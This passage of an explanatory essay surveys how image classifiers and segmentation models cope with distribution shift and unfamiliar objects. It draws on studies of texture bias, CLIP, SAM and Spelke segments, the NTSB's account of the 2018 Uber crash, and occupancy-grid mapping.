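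Sometimes a model's accuracy on data like its training set does not predict its accuracy on other data at all. One of Miller and colleagues' tasks was to detect tumours in tissue slides. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals in the training set, accuracy on slides from another hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently.

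### Texture where people see shape

Networks could lose accuracy in these tests because they rely on properties that usually accompany an object but do not define it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used a program that transfers the style of one picture to another, and made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 kinds of object.

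People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of the 16 kinds. The researchers counted only answers that matched the shape or the texture. Of these, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

These networks had learned to detect features that many objects share. Elephant skin can appear anywhere on an elephant in any pose, and a network that detects it could respond to an elephant-like animal that nobody had listed. But texture is the wrong feature to rely on for naming a cat shown with another animal's skin, or a plate photographed from an odd angle against an unfamiliar carpet.

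Texture was enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only examine patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are far too small to show an object's overall shape. Its top five guesses still included the right label for 70% of the test photographs.

The researchers then removed this shortcut by repainting every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures went by shape 81% of the time. It also coped better with almost every distortion they tried, despite not having trained on any of them, but did worse with blur. The same type of network can therefore learn shapes when its training requires them.

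However, this lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture, and then briefly on ordinary photographs alone, raised it to 76.7%.

Classifiers can also use the background as a shortcut. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes a test in which researchers replaced the background of each picture with plain grey. Most networks did worse, which suggests that they had relied on the background. The strongest did better, as though the background had interfered. Rotating the background behind an upright object also made the weaker networks do worse but did not affect the strongest. So by 2022 the best networks had largely overcome this weakness.

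### Attempts at a remedy

If networks rely on clues that hold only in some places, one remedy is to train them on photos from several places and keep only the clues that hold in all of them. *Invariant risk minimisation*, a method from 2019, searches for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment, whereas plain training minimises the average error over all the examples.

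In an invented example, a network learns to recognise cows from photographs taken in two countries. Body shape gives the right answer 90% of the time in both countries, while grass gives it 95% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Plain training will probably make some use of grass, but the invariant method should discard it because its reliability varies. If grass is right 95% of the time in both countries, however, the photographs contain no evidence that it is a poor clue, and the network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The method therefore needs training environments that differ in how reliable the misleading clues are, and a designer may not know which clues those are.

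A further, practical objection is that methods in this family have mostly been limited to tables of data rather than pictures, as Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *ODP-Bench*.

One standard task in this field uses photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz used a test suite called DomainBed (2020) to compare many specialised methods with plain training, and found that plain training did about as well under the same conditions. Little had apparently changed by 2025, when Yu and colleagues wrote that no current algorithm had shown a significant improvement over plain training.

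One could defend the specialised methods by arguing that paintings and cartoons are artificial tests. The WILDS collection uses shifts that occur in real applications, such as wildlife cameras in new locations, satellite images from later years, and the tissue slides from another hospital. For the slides, Miller and colleagues found that strongly varying the training pictures made accuracy at the new hospital less erratic, but large differences between models remained. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet did not make accuracy there easier to predict.

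### Kinds that are not on the list

In all these tests, the right label was among those the network could choose. When an object's kind is not among a closed-set classifier's labels, at best an added detector can flag the object. The simplest detector flags an image when the highest softmax probability is below a threshold. That probability stays the same if all the scores it is computed from fall by the same amount, so the detector misses such a drop.

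The *energy score* also takes the overall size of the scores into account. Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Temp-SCONE*, define it as

energy = −log [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … ]

with one term for each category. For the earlier example, with scores of 4 for "car", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "dog", the sum is 58.32, so the energy is −4.07. Subtracting 10 from each score raises the energy by 10, to 5.93. Familiar pictures should have low energy, so a threshold of 0 would accept the first picture as a car and flag the second. In practice designers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts a large majority of familiar pictures.

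How well a classifier detects a new kind of object depends on how much that kind differs from those in its training data. For a network trained on dogs, random noise is a *far* novelty and a fox is a *near* one. Benchmarks such as OpenOOD report the two separately because averaging them could hide poor results on near novelties. Softmax detectors, for example, have done much better on noise than on the harder set of unseen ImageNet categories.

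The energy score is unlikely to help much with near novelties. When one score is well above the rest, the energy is close to the negative of that score, as with 4 and −4.07 above. Detectors that used the highest raw score had no advantage over softmax on the harder ImageNet set. A fox that produces a high "dog" score will look like a dog by both measures.

Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions can also have high energy. Naiknaware and colleagues describe an earlier detector that set its boundary at zero and often mistook these objects for new kinds. A later method, SCONE, trains the network to give familiar objects energies well below zero, even when they look different, which leaves a gap between them and the new kinds.

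SCONE learns from unlabelled pictures gathered where the system is in use, some of which show new kinds of object. It can therefore help with new kinds that have already begun to appear, which is easier than recognising one as new the first time it appears. Naiknaware and colleagues found that SCONE got considerably worse when the surroundings changed over time. Their version penalises abrupt changes in the network's confidence from one period to the next. It did better than SCONE on pictures that changed gradually over the years, but only about as well on unrelated collections shown one after another.

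### Predicting failure without labels

An operator who cannot prevent a classifier's failures might still want to know how often they occur. This is hard to measure because new photographs usually have no labels. Yu and colleagues tested ten methods of predicting accuracy from unlabelled pictures, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets that differed from the training data.

Average thresholded confidence is one of the better methods for predicting a network's accuracy on new photographs. If a network labels 800 out of 1,000 familiar photographs correctly, the method finds the confidence level that the network exceeds on exactly 800 of the 1,000. If the network exceeds that level on only 650 out of 1,000 new photographs, the method predicts an accuracy of 65%. Another method compares the labels that different networks give to the same new photographs, and assumes that networks which agree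 more often are more accurate.

Yu and colleagues scored each method by how closely its ranking of the models matched the true ranking. A score of 1 means the two rankings were the same, 0 means they were unrelated, and −1 means the predicted ranking was reversed. They counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7.

| Test set | What differs from training | Confidence method | Agreement method | Effective methods, out of 10 |
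|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet retest | Newly collected photographs | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial damage, at full strength | 0.933 | 0.933 | 4 |
| ObjectNet | Poses and rooms | 0.794 | 0.973 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs | Camera locations | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Tissue slides | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays | Patient group | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods generally work for artificial damage and fail for natural shifts. The contrast is less clear for networks trained on ImageNet, where slightly more methods were effective on ObjectNet and the retest than on damaged photographs. The failures seem to come mainly from misleading clues. In one collection of portraits, most of the blond people in the training pictures are women, and networks confidently label blond men as not blond. Methods that rely on confidence therefore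 predict success on pictures the network gets wrong.

A score near 1 means that an operator could pick the best of several networks for a new location, but even the best one might still be too inaccurate to use. The test sets also contain only kinds of object that the networks had trained on. Yu and colleagues, for example, used only the 113 ObjectNet kinds that are also in ImageNet, so their results do not show what these methods would predict for pictures of kinds the networks had not trained on.

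## Web-trained models that outline and name objects without a fixed list

The ImageNet classifiers could only assign a picture one of 1,000 labels. In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that compares a picture with any phrase a user types, so a user can look for bicycles just by typing the word. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text, which nobody had sorted into categories.

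### How CLIP replaces the list

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a phrase into a list of the same length. If each list is treated as an arrow from a common starting point, the similarity of picture and phrase is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

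OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, describes the training task as picking out which of 32,768 randomly chosen snippets of text came with a given picture. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take N pictures and their N captions, and calculate all N² similarities.
2. Multiply each similarity by a scaling factor to get a score.
3. For each picture, apply softmax to its N scores. The picture's loss is −log(probability of its own caption).
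4. Do the same for each caption across the N pictures, and average all the losses.
5. Adjust both encoders slightly to reduce the average.

This average is called a *contrastive loss* because it is low only when the model rates the correct pairs well above the wrong ones. If the model gives a picture's own caption a probability of 0.9, the loss for that picture is 0.11, while blind guessing among 32,768 captions gives a loss of 10.4.

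After training, CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". Suppose a user offers it three phrases for a picture of a bicycle, then adds a fourth. With invented similarities and a scaling factor of 100, softmax gives:

| Phrase | Similarity | Probability with three phrases | Probability with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a car" | 0.22 | 0.981 | 0.0003 |
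| "a photo of a pedestrian" | 0.18 | 0.018 | under 0.0001 |
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.15 | 0.001 | under 0.0001 |
| "a photo of a bicycle" | 0.30 | not offered | 0.9997 |

The user can extend the list without retraining the model. But CLIP still has to choose from the phrases it is given, so if the user doesn't include "bicycle", it can label a picture of a bicycle "car" with 98% confidence. OpenAI found a more harmful example. When the choices were labels for race plus words such as "criminal" and "animal", CLIP put about 32% of pictures of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. Adding "child" to the choices reduced this to about 9%.

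### Results on the shifted tests

Researchers call this use of CLIP *zero-shot* because it needs no labelled examples from the test's own training set. A 2016 system that used words from Flickr captions had reached 11.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy there without using any of ImageNet's training examples, and OpenAI reported that it narrowed the accuracy gap between ordinary and shifted tests by up to 75%.

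One of the smaller versions of CLIP scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on the 2019 retest. The line for earlier networks gives 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2%, so CLIP was almost 6 points above it. The best of the earlier networks trained on larger collections was about 2 points above the line. But on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd poses, the same version of CLIP scored 44%, far below human accuracy.

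OpenAI also fitted a new final classifier to CLIP's features, using ImageNet's training examples. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted tests did not improve. Zero-shot CLIP was barely better than guessing at counting the objects in a picture or judging how close the nearest car was. It read only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, which OpenAI attributed to a lack of such images in CLIP's training data. A much simpler classifier trained on those digits can do better.

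### Better generalisation or wider coverage

That explanation of the digits suggests that CLIP may have looked robust only because the web already contained pictures like the ones in the tests. A sketch of a dog is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but perhaps not for one trained on much of the web.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the language. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. When accuracy on shifted tests was plotted against accuracy on ordinary tests, both models lay on roughly the same line, and neither came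 close to OpenAI's CLIP in effective robustness.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed nearly all the language. They trained a network on 15 million captioned Flickr pictures without using the captions. They then gave it labels for 11% of the pictures, which they got by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Changing the wording of the phrases or using other contrastive methods on ImageNet did not produce CLIP's robustness either.

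Fang and colleagues concluded that almost all of it came from the variety of the training pictures. Captions helped indirectly, because they let researchers use varied pictures without paying anyone to label them consistently. But the experiments could not determine what kind of variety mattered.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether the training set, the web collection LAION-400M with redundant pictures removed, contained near-copies of the test pictures. About 3% of the pictures in a test of black-and-white sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet.

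For each test picture, the researchers measured how similar the closest ImageNet training photograph was, then deleted every LAION picture that was closer still. This made the web collection no more similar to the test than ImageNet was. For the sketches it meant deleting 8.3 million pictures from a combined set of 201 million. They then trained CLIP again from scratch:

| Training set | ImageNet | Sketches | Art and other renditions |
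|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without pictures too close to the sketches | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without pictures too close to any of six tests | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

A network trained only on ImageNet, with similar accuracy on ordinary images, would probably score about 14% on the sketches. Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. This seems to be good though incomplete evidence of generalisation, because, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out, their method deleted only sketches that closely resembled the test sketches and left many others. A model could have learned what sketches look like from the remaining sketches of cats, and what dogs look like from photographs.

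Some of the same researchers closed this gap a year later with *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural pictures kept fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions had flat or simplified texture, as most sketches and paintings do. They used these labels to train classifiers to sort the whole collection, set strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted as natural were natural.

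At least 7.9% of the roughly 200 million pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. Even the 2023 collection with near-copies removed contained about 12 million renditions. The researchers also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs with drawings. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural pictures alone, it did significantly worse on renditions. They concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles.

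"Illusion" is perhaps too strong, since training on one style did carry over to the other to some degree, and the 2023 result shows that CLIP did not need a close match for each test picture. But it evidently did need to see many renditions of something. These experiments also concern covariate shift, so even complete success with sketches would not show what CLIP does with an object that nobody has photographed or described.

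*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested whether a model can combine a style it has seen with a kind of object it has seen only in other styles, by systematically varying which styles and kinds appeared together in training. Models needed a variety of styles in training to cope with either wholly new styles or new pairings of style and kind. Surprisingly, a model sometimes did worse on a new pairing than on a style it had never seen. One possible reason is that a model trained on many sketches but none of dogs may learn to treat sketch-like lines as evidence against "dog". The experiments on unseen combinations of shapes and colours showed the same need for varied pairings.

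### Rare kinds of object

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked at kinds instead of styles. They compiled 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of object, from 27 tests and counted how often each occurred in the training collections. A picture counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found it, since captions often mention things the picture doesn't show. They compared the counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 models that generate pictures from text.

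Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pictures)

As an invented example, if a concept with 100 pictures scores 30% and each tenfold increase adds 8 points, reaching 38% takes 900 more pictures, the next 8 points take 9,000, and the 8 after that take 90,000. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the collections, so most were among the hardest to improve. Largely the same concepts were rare in each collection, so gathering more of the web in the same way would mostly add pictures of things that were already common.

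Common things might be easier to recognise, or their test pictures might have more near-copies in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues addressed the second possibility by removing the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures. Accuracy fell, but the straight-line trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with a deliberately different mix of concepts, which makes it harder to attribute to the web's mix.

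They then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models, including some trained on OpenAI's and Google's private collections, scored up to 20 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. Picture generators also had trouble, and some failed to draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument.

This may not be a fixed limit. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was closing. Part of the gap may also come from fine distinctions rather than rarity, since most people would find it hard to tell a wormsnake from other snakes.

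The formula also cannot be extended to an object with no training pictures, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. CLIP may still describe such an object sensibly, for example as "a metal frame with two wheels", if the parts of the description are familiar. Counting how often the object's name appears in the training data would miss this success. Still, Udandarao and colleagues' results make it hard to treat a high zero-shot score as evidence about new kinds, because "zero-shot" means only that nobody supplied examples for the test, and the web training data may have included thousands.

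### Outlines without names

All of these scores depend on names, which are poor evidence of whether a network has detected an object. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in April 2023, gives better evidence because it outputs no names. A user clicks on a picture or draws a box, and SAM returns a *mask*, which marks each pixel as inside or outside the thing indicated.

An image encoder first converts the picture into a grid of features. A smaller network then combines these with the position of the click and produces three masks, each with an estimate of its quality. It produces several because a click on a bicycle's saddle, for example, could mean the saddle, the bicycle, or the bicycle and its rider. During training, Meta penalised errors only in the best of the three masks, so the others could represent other interpretations of the click.

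The usual score for a mask is the area it shares with the correct mask, divided by the total area the two cover together. If a bicycle covers 10,000 pixels and the model marks 9,000, of which 8,500 are correct, the score is 8,500 / (10,000 + 9,000 − 8,500) = 0.81. The score does not measure whether the bicycle is named correctly, because the model does not name the objects it outlines.

Meta trained SAM on 11 million photographs with about 1.1 billion masks. People drew or corrected masks in the early rounds, but the model produced nearly all the masks in the final set. Meta then tested it on 23 other image collections, including X-rays of luggage and microscope pictures of cells. Given a single click, it did better than a strong earlier program on 16 of the 23. Results on medical scans have been mixed and tend to be worse where a tumour or organ has a faint edge, though a person without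 medical training might fail on these too.

SAM can outline a bicycle although nobody trained it to recognise bicycles or anything else. Rebel Science was therefore wrong to claim, as a general rule, that a deep network cannot perceive a bicycle unless it has been trained to recognise one. A defender could object that SAM's training photographs surely included many outlined bicycles, which is true. The luggage X-rays and the cells are partial evidence against this objection, since they look very unlike ordinary photographs. But they are better evidence about new kinds of picture than about new kinds of object, because 11 million photographs probably contain most everyday things. Settling the matter would require testing SAM on objects known to be missing from the photographs.

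The user's click also helps by pointing the model to a location. SAM's automatic mode instead places a grid of clicks over the whole picture and keeps the masks that seem reliable. These usually cover the objects, but also shadows, printed letters and patches of colour on a shirt. A mask therefore marks a region that is distinct from its surroundings, whether or not it is a solid object, so a car that braked for every mask would also brake for painted road markings.

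SAM 2, released in 2024, extended the method to video, so a user could click on an object once and the model would follow it from frame to frame. The next version, described in *SAM 3* (2025), uses names again. It takes a short phrase and outlines everything in a picture or video that matches it. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) gives the example of asking for all ripe apples. SAM 3 has to find the apples by matching the phrase with what is in the picture, without the click that gives SAM 2 an object's location.

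On a new test of this task, SAM 3 doubled the performance of earlier systems. Its developers acknowledge that it struggles with terms from outside the fields it trained on, and that fixing this takes further training. But it can still outline whatever a user points at, as earlier versions could. It can therefore have trouble finding an object by an unfamiliar name and still outline that object when someone clicks on it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that perceiving depends on recognising. SAM 3 also accepts an example picture in place of a phrase, so a user can ask for more things like a gadget that has no name, though the model identifies the kind only in the sense of finding other members of it.

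### Bodies that move together

Research on infants suggests that SAM's masks lack information about which parts move together as a single body. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that moved back and forth behind a block, with only its ends visible. When the infants had lost interest, the experimenters took the block away and showed them either one complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, as though these were new to them. They showed no such preference when the rod had stayed still behind the block. Kellman and Spelke inferred that infants use common motion to work out what belongs to a single body.

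Spelke went on to argue that infants expect an object to hold together, have boundaries and move as a whole. Knowledge of kinds seems to come later. In a 1996 study by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, a toy duck and a toy truck came out from behind a screen one at a time. When the screen dropped to reveal only one toy, twelve-month-olds seemed surprised but ten-month-olds did not. The younger infants could apparently track an object without using its kind to tell it from another. Looking times are indirect evidence of what infants expect. The ability may be partly learned, since newborns do not respond to the hidden rod as four-month-olds do, but it appears before infants learn most names.

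*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (2025) applies this idea to pictures. It defines a Spelke object as a group of physical things that reliably move together when forces act on them. A mug and its handle make one segment, and a printed flower on the mug makes none. The researchers built a model, SpelkeNet, that predicts how the parts of a still picture might move. To find a segment, they:

1. choose a place where something seems likely to move if pushed;
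2. apply a "virtual poke" there and have the model predict the motion of every part of the picture;
3. repeat this with different pokes;
4. group the places whose predicted motions go together.

If the handle moves in nearly every prediction in which the mug moves, and the table rarely does, the procedure groups the handle with the mug and leaves out the table, without using any object names. SpelkeNet did better than SAM on SpelkeBench, a test the same researchers made for this task. SAM was trained to reproduce many kinds of mask, including masks of parts and patterns, so the comparison partly measures how well each model's training suited the test.

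*Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026), which also uses SpelkeBench, reports that the benchmark's makers took 500 internet pictures that already had outlines and filtered out shapeless background regions and kinds of object that cannot move. They also hand-outlined the movable things in 50 pictures from robots. So although the definition ignores categories, the makers relied on them to decide what could move, and the test still covers mostly familiar things. The correct answers for the internet pictures are also judgements about what *would* move, since nobody could push the objects in them.

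The definition also has some awkward cases. A bicycle moves as one body if someone lifts it, but pushing the pedal turns the wheel and leaves the frame in place. If the bicycle is chained to a railing, it may hardly move at all. Averaging over many pokes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Still, for a robot, knowing which parts move together when it pulls is probably more useful than an outline that follows a patch of paint.

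### New objects and frontier models

The most capable general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 accept pictures as well as text and answer in sentences. They have no list of labels, and unlike CLIP they don't need the user to suggest any. Given a picture of an unfamiliar device, such a model can describe the parts, guess what the device is for, or reply that it can't identify it. In principle, one answer could show that the model has registered, flagged and partly identified the object.

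Establishing that the object was new to the model is much harder. Researchers could search the training pictures in LAION, delete some and train again, but outsiders cannot do this with the leading commercial models, whose developers do not publish their training data. A rare object may have thousands of pictures online, and a newly released product may have appeared in leaks, advertisements and reviews of its predecessor before the model's training ended. A model may also read the maker's name on the case, which can let it name a gadget without recognising its shape. CLIP had already learned to read some printed text from web pictures.

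When a model learns a new name from one or a few pictures, the kind of object may already be familiar to it. Researchers gave Frozen, a 2021 model from the AI company DeepMind, a few pictures labelled with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", then asked it which word fitted another picture. It did somewhat better than chance with two words to choose from. But the pictures showed ordinary kinds of object from ImageNet, so the test measured whether Frozen could attach a new word to a familiar category.

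A clean test would need objects designed and made after the model's training ended, with no text on them, and photographs never posted online. The examiner would show the model one photograph with an invented name, then ask it to pick out the same kind of object from new angles among similar-looking objects. Some trials should include none of the named objects, to check whether the model wrongly picks one anyway. Running the same trials with familiar objects would show how much of any failure was due to novelty. Each new model would need a fresh set of objects, since the developer might have trained on the old one. No published test of the 2025–2026 frontier models appears to meet all these conditions.

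Even a perfect set of invented objects would have surfaces, hinges and handles like those in millions of web pictures. A good score would therefore support the argument that the model copes with new objects because they share parts with familiar ones, but it would not show that the model could manage without those parts. Testing how much familiar parts matter would require both objects that rearrange common parts and objects with few recognisable parts, such as a gel that changes shape when touched.

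## The 2018 Uber crash and the turn to mapping occupied space

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The system was in control, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

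The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's records, which show how it labelled her at each moment and what path it predicted for her.

### The last six seconds

The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown, then predicted the object's path and planned the car's route around it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

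| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | No |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | No |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two above | No |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No |
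| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still | Partly |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Yes |

Herzberg was walking steadily from the car's left to its right, but none of the predictions showed her crossing the road. The car slowed slightly to prepare for a right turn, not in response to her.

The system normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a presumed goal, such as following a lane. Three rules interfered with this:

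- *A new label erased the object's history.* Each time the system relabelled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been before.
- *An object labelled "other" had no goal.* The system assumed it was standing still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- *A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either.* The system could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

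The system never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the exception for pedestrians did not apply to her. When it kept the label of vehicle or bicycle long enough to make a prediction, it wrongly expected her to travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

The system passed two of the four tests, registering Herzberg early and repeatedly flagging her as unknown, but it did not identify her or act suitably. Flagging her may even have made matters worse, because the system treated objects classed as "other" as stationary. Its designers could instead have made it allow for such objects moving in any direction.

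The system had labels for both people and bicycles, so Herzberg was also not a new kind of object in the way a kangaroo would be. The combination of the two probably caused its classification errors. A person crossing away from a crosswalk was foreseeable too. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for such pedestrians, but its software had no rule for them.

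### Why the car did not brake

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car had to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or change its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began.

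After that second, the system was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The recorded speeds suggest that removing the suppression alone would have helped little at this stage. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the one-second suppression began, and it covered almost 19 m of that before the suppression ended. If it had instead braked at once, as hard as its limits allowed, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the 5 m/s³ jerk limit made the braking build up slowly. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. The more serious mistake was not predicting her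 path earlier.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone, which was streaming a television programme, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have impaired.

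The NTSB expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so it gave much weight to the safeguards around it. Uber had weakened several of these. Five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the standard braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of the crash because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. But Volvo's system also relied on detecting pedestrians and cyclists, so these results are not evidence that a driving system can do without labels.

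When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its system kept an object's history after relabelling it and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had ended the one-second suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even if this would only make a collision less severe. Volvo's system stayed on, and each car carried two people. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran newer software on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, the software labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. But the engineers already knew about this crash when they changed the software, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle another situation they had not planned for.

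### A map that needs no labels

A car can also represent its surroundings without first identifying each object. It divides the space around it into small cells and estimates the probability that something occupies each one. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed this method, the *occupancy grid*, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s for robots with sonar. Like Marr's sketch of visible surfaces, the grid describes a bicycle and an unknown machine in the same terms.

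A laser pulse that returns from 20 m away is evidence that the cell at 20 m is occupied and that the cells in front of it are empty. It says nothing about the cells behind. To combine many such readings, a program converts each probability p into its *log-odds*, log[p / (1 − p)], which is 0 when p is 0.5. For a cell that starts at 0.5, the update is then a simple addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log[r / (1 − r)]

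where r is the probability of occupation that the new reading alone would give. Suppose three readings in a row each give 0.7. Each adds log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85:

| Readings | Log-odds | Probability that the cell is occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.93 |

A reading of 0.3 would subtract 0.85 again. None of this depends on what kind of object is in the cell.

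The addition assumes that the readings are independent. If a wet road reflects the laser the same way on every scan, three wrong readings raise the probability to 0.93, as three correct ones would. The method also needs the sensor to receive some signal from the object, and a chain across a driveway, like those Waymo's cars later hit, may return very few pulses.

Moving objects cause a different problem, because the map can be slow to register them. After ten readings of 0.3, an empty stretch of road has log-odds of −8.5. If someone then steps onto it, it takes ten readings of 0.7 to get back to even odds and three more to reach 0.93, or 1.3 seconds at ten scans per second. Designers therefore usually limit how far a cell's log-odds can go. With a limit of −2.54, six readings are enough to reach 0.93, but a few false readings can also create an obstacle that is not there.

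### Learned maps and moving cells

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which do not measure distance directly. At its AI Day in September 2022, the company presented an *occupancy network*, a neural network that takes video from the car's eight cameras and predicts which cells around the car are occupied. It also predicts how the contents of each cell are moving, which Tesla called occupancy flow.

One of Tesla's examples was a bus with two sections joined in the middle. A conventional detector, which draws a box around each object, has to fit the bending bus into one box or two. The occupancy network could follow the curve, and it showed the front of the bus starting to move before the back. This was Tesla's own demonstration, not an independent test.

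Academic researchers had published a similar idea for lidar. *MotionNet* (Wu, Chen and Metaxas, 2020) takes a series of laser scans and predicts a category and a motion for each cell of an overhead map. In one of the paper's examples, a detector that draws boxes missed a person in a wheelchair, a kind of object absent from the training data, but MotionNet still marked the cells as occupied and moving.

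Published tests suggest that such networks are better at locating objects than at labelling them. In *ProOOD*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that predicts a three-dimensional map from a single camera image. They measured overlap as for SAM's masks, but with volumes instead of areas. The score was 46.8% for occupied cells of any kind. When the label also had to be right, the score averaged 18.1% across 19 labels, with 27.6% for cars, 4.1% for bicycles and 2.5% for people.

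Small objects are harder to score well on, because a 20 cm error in position can ruin the overlap for a bicycle but hardly affects a road. The test also includes places the camera cannot see, where the system has to guess. Still, the system does not label people reliably enough for a car to safely wait for that label before reacting.

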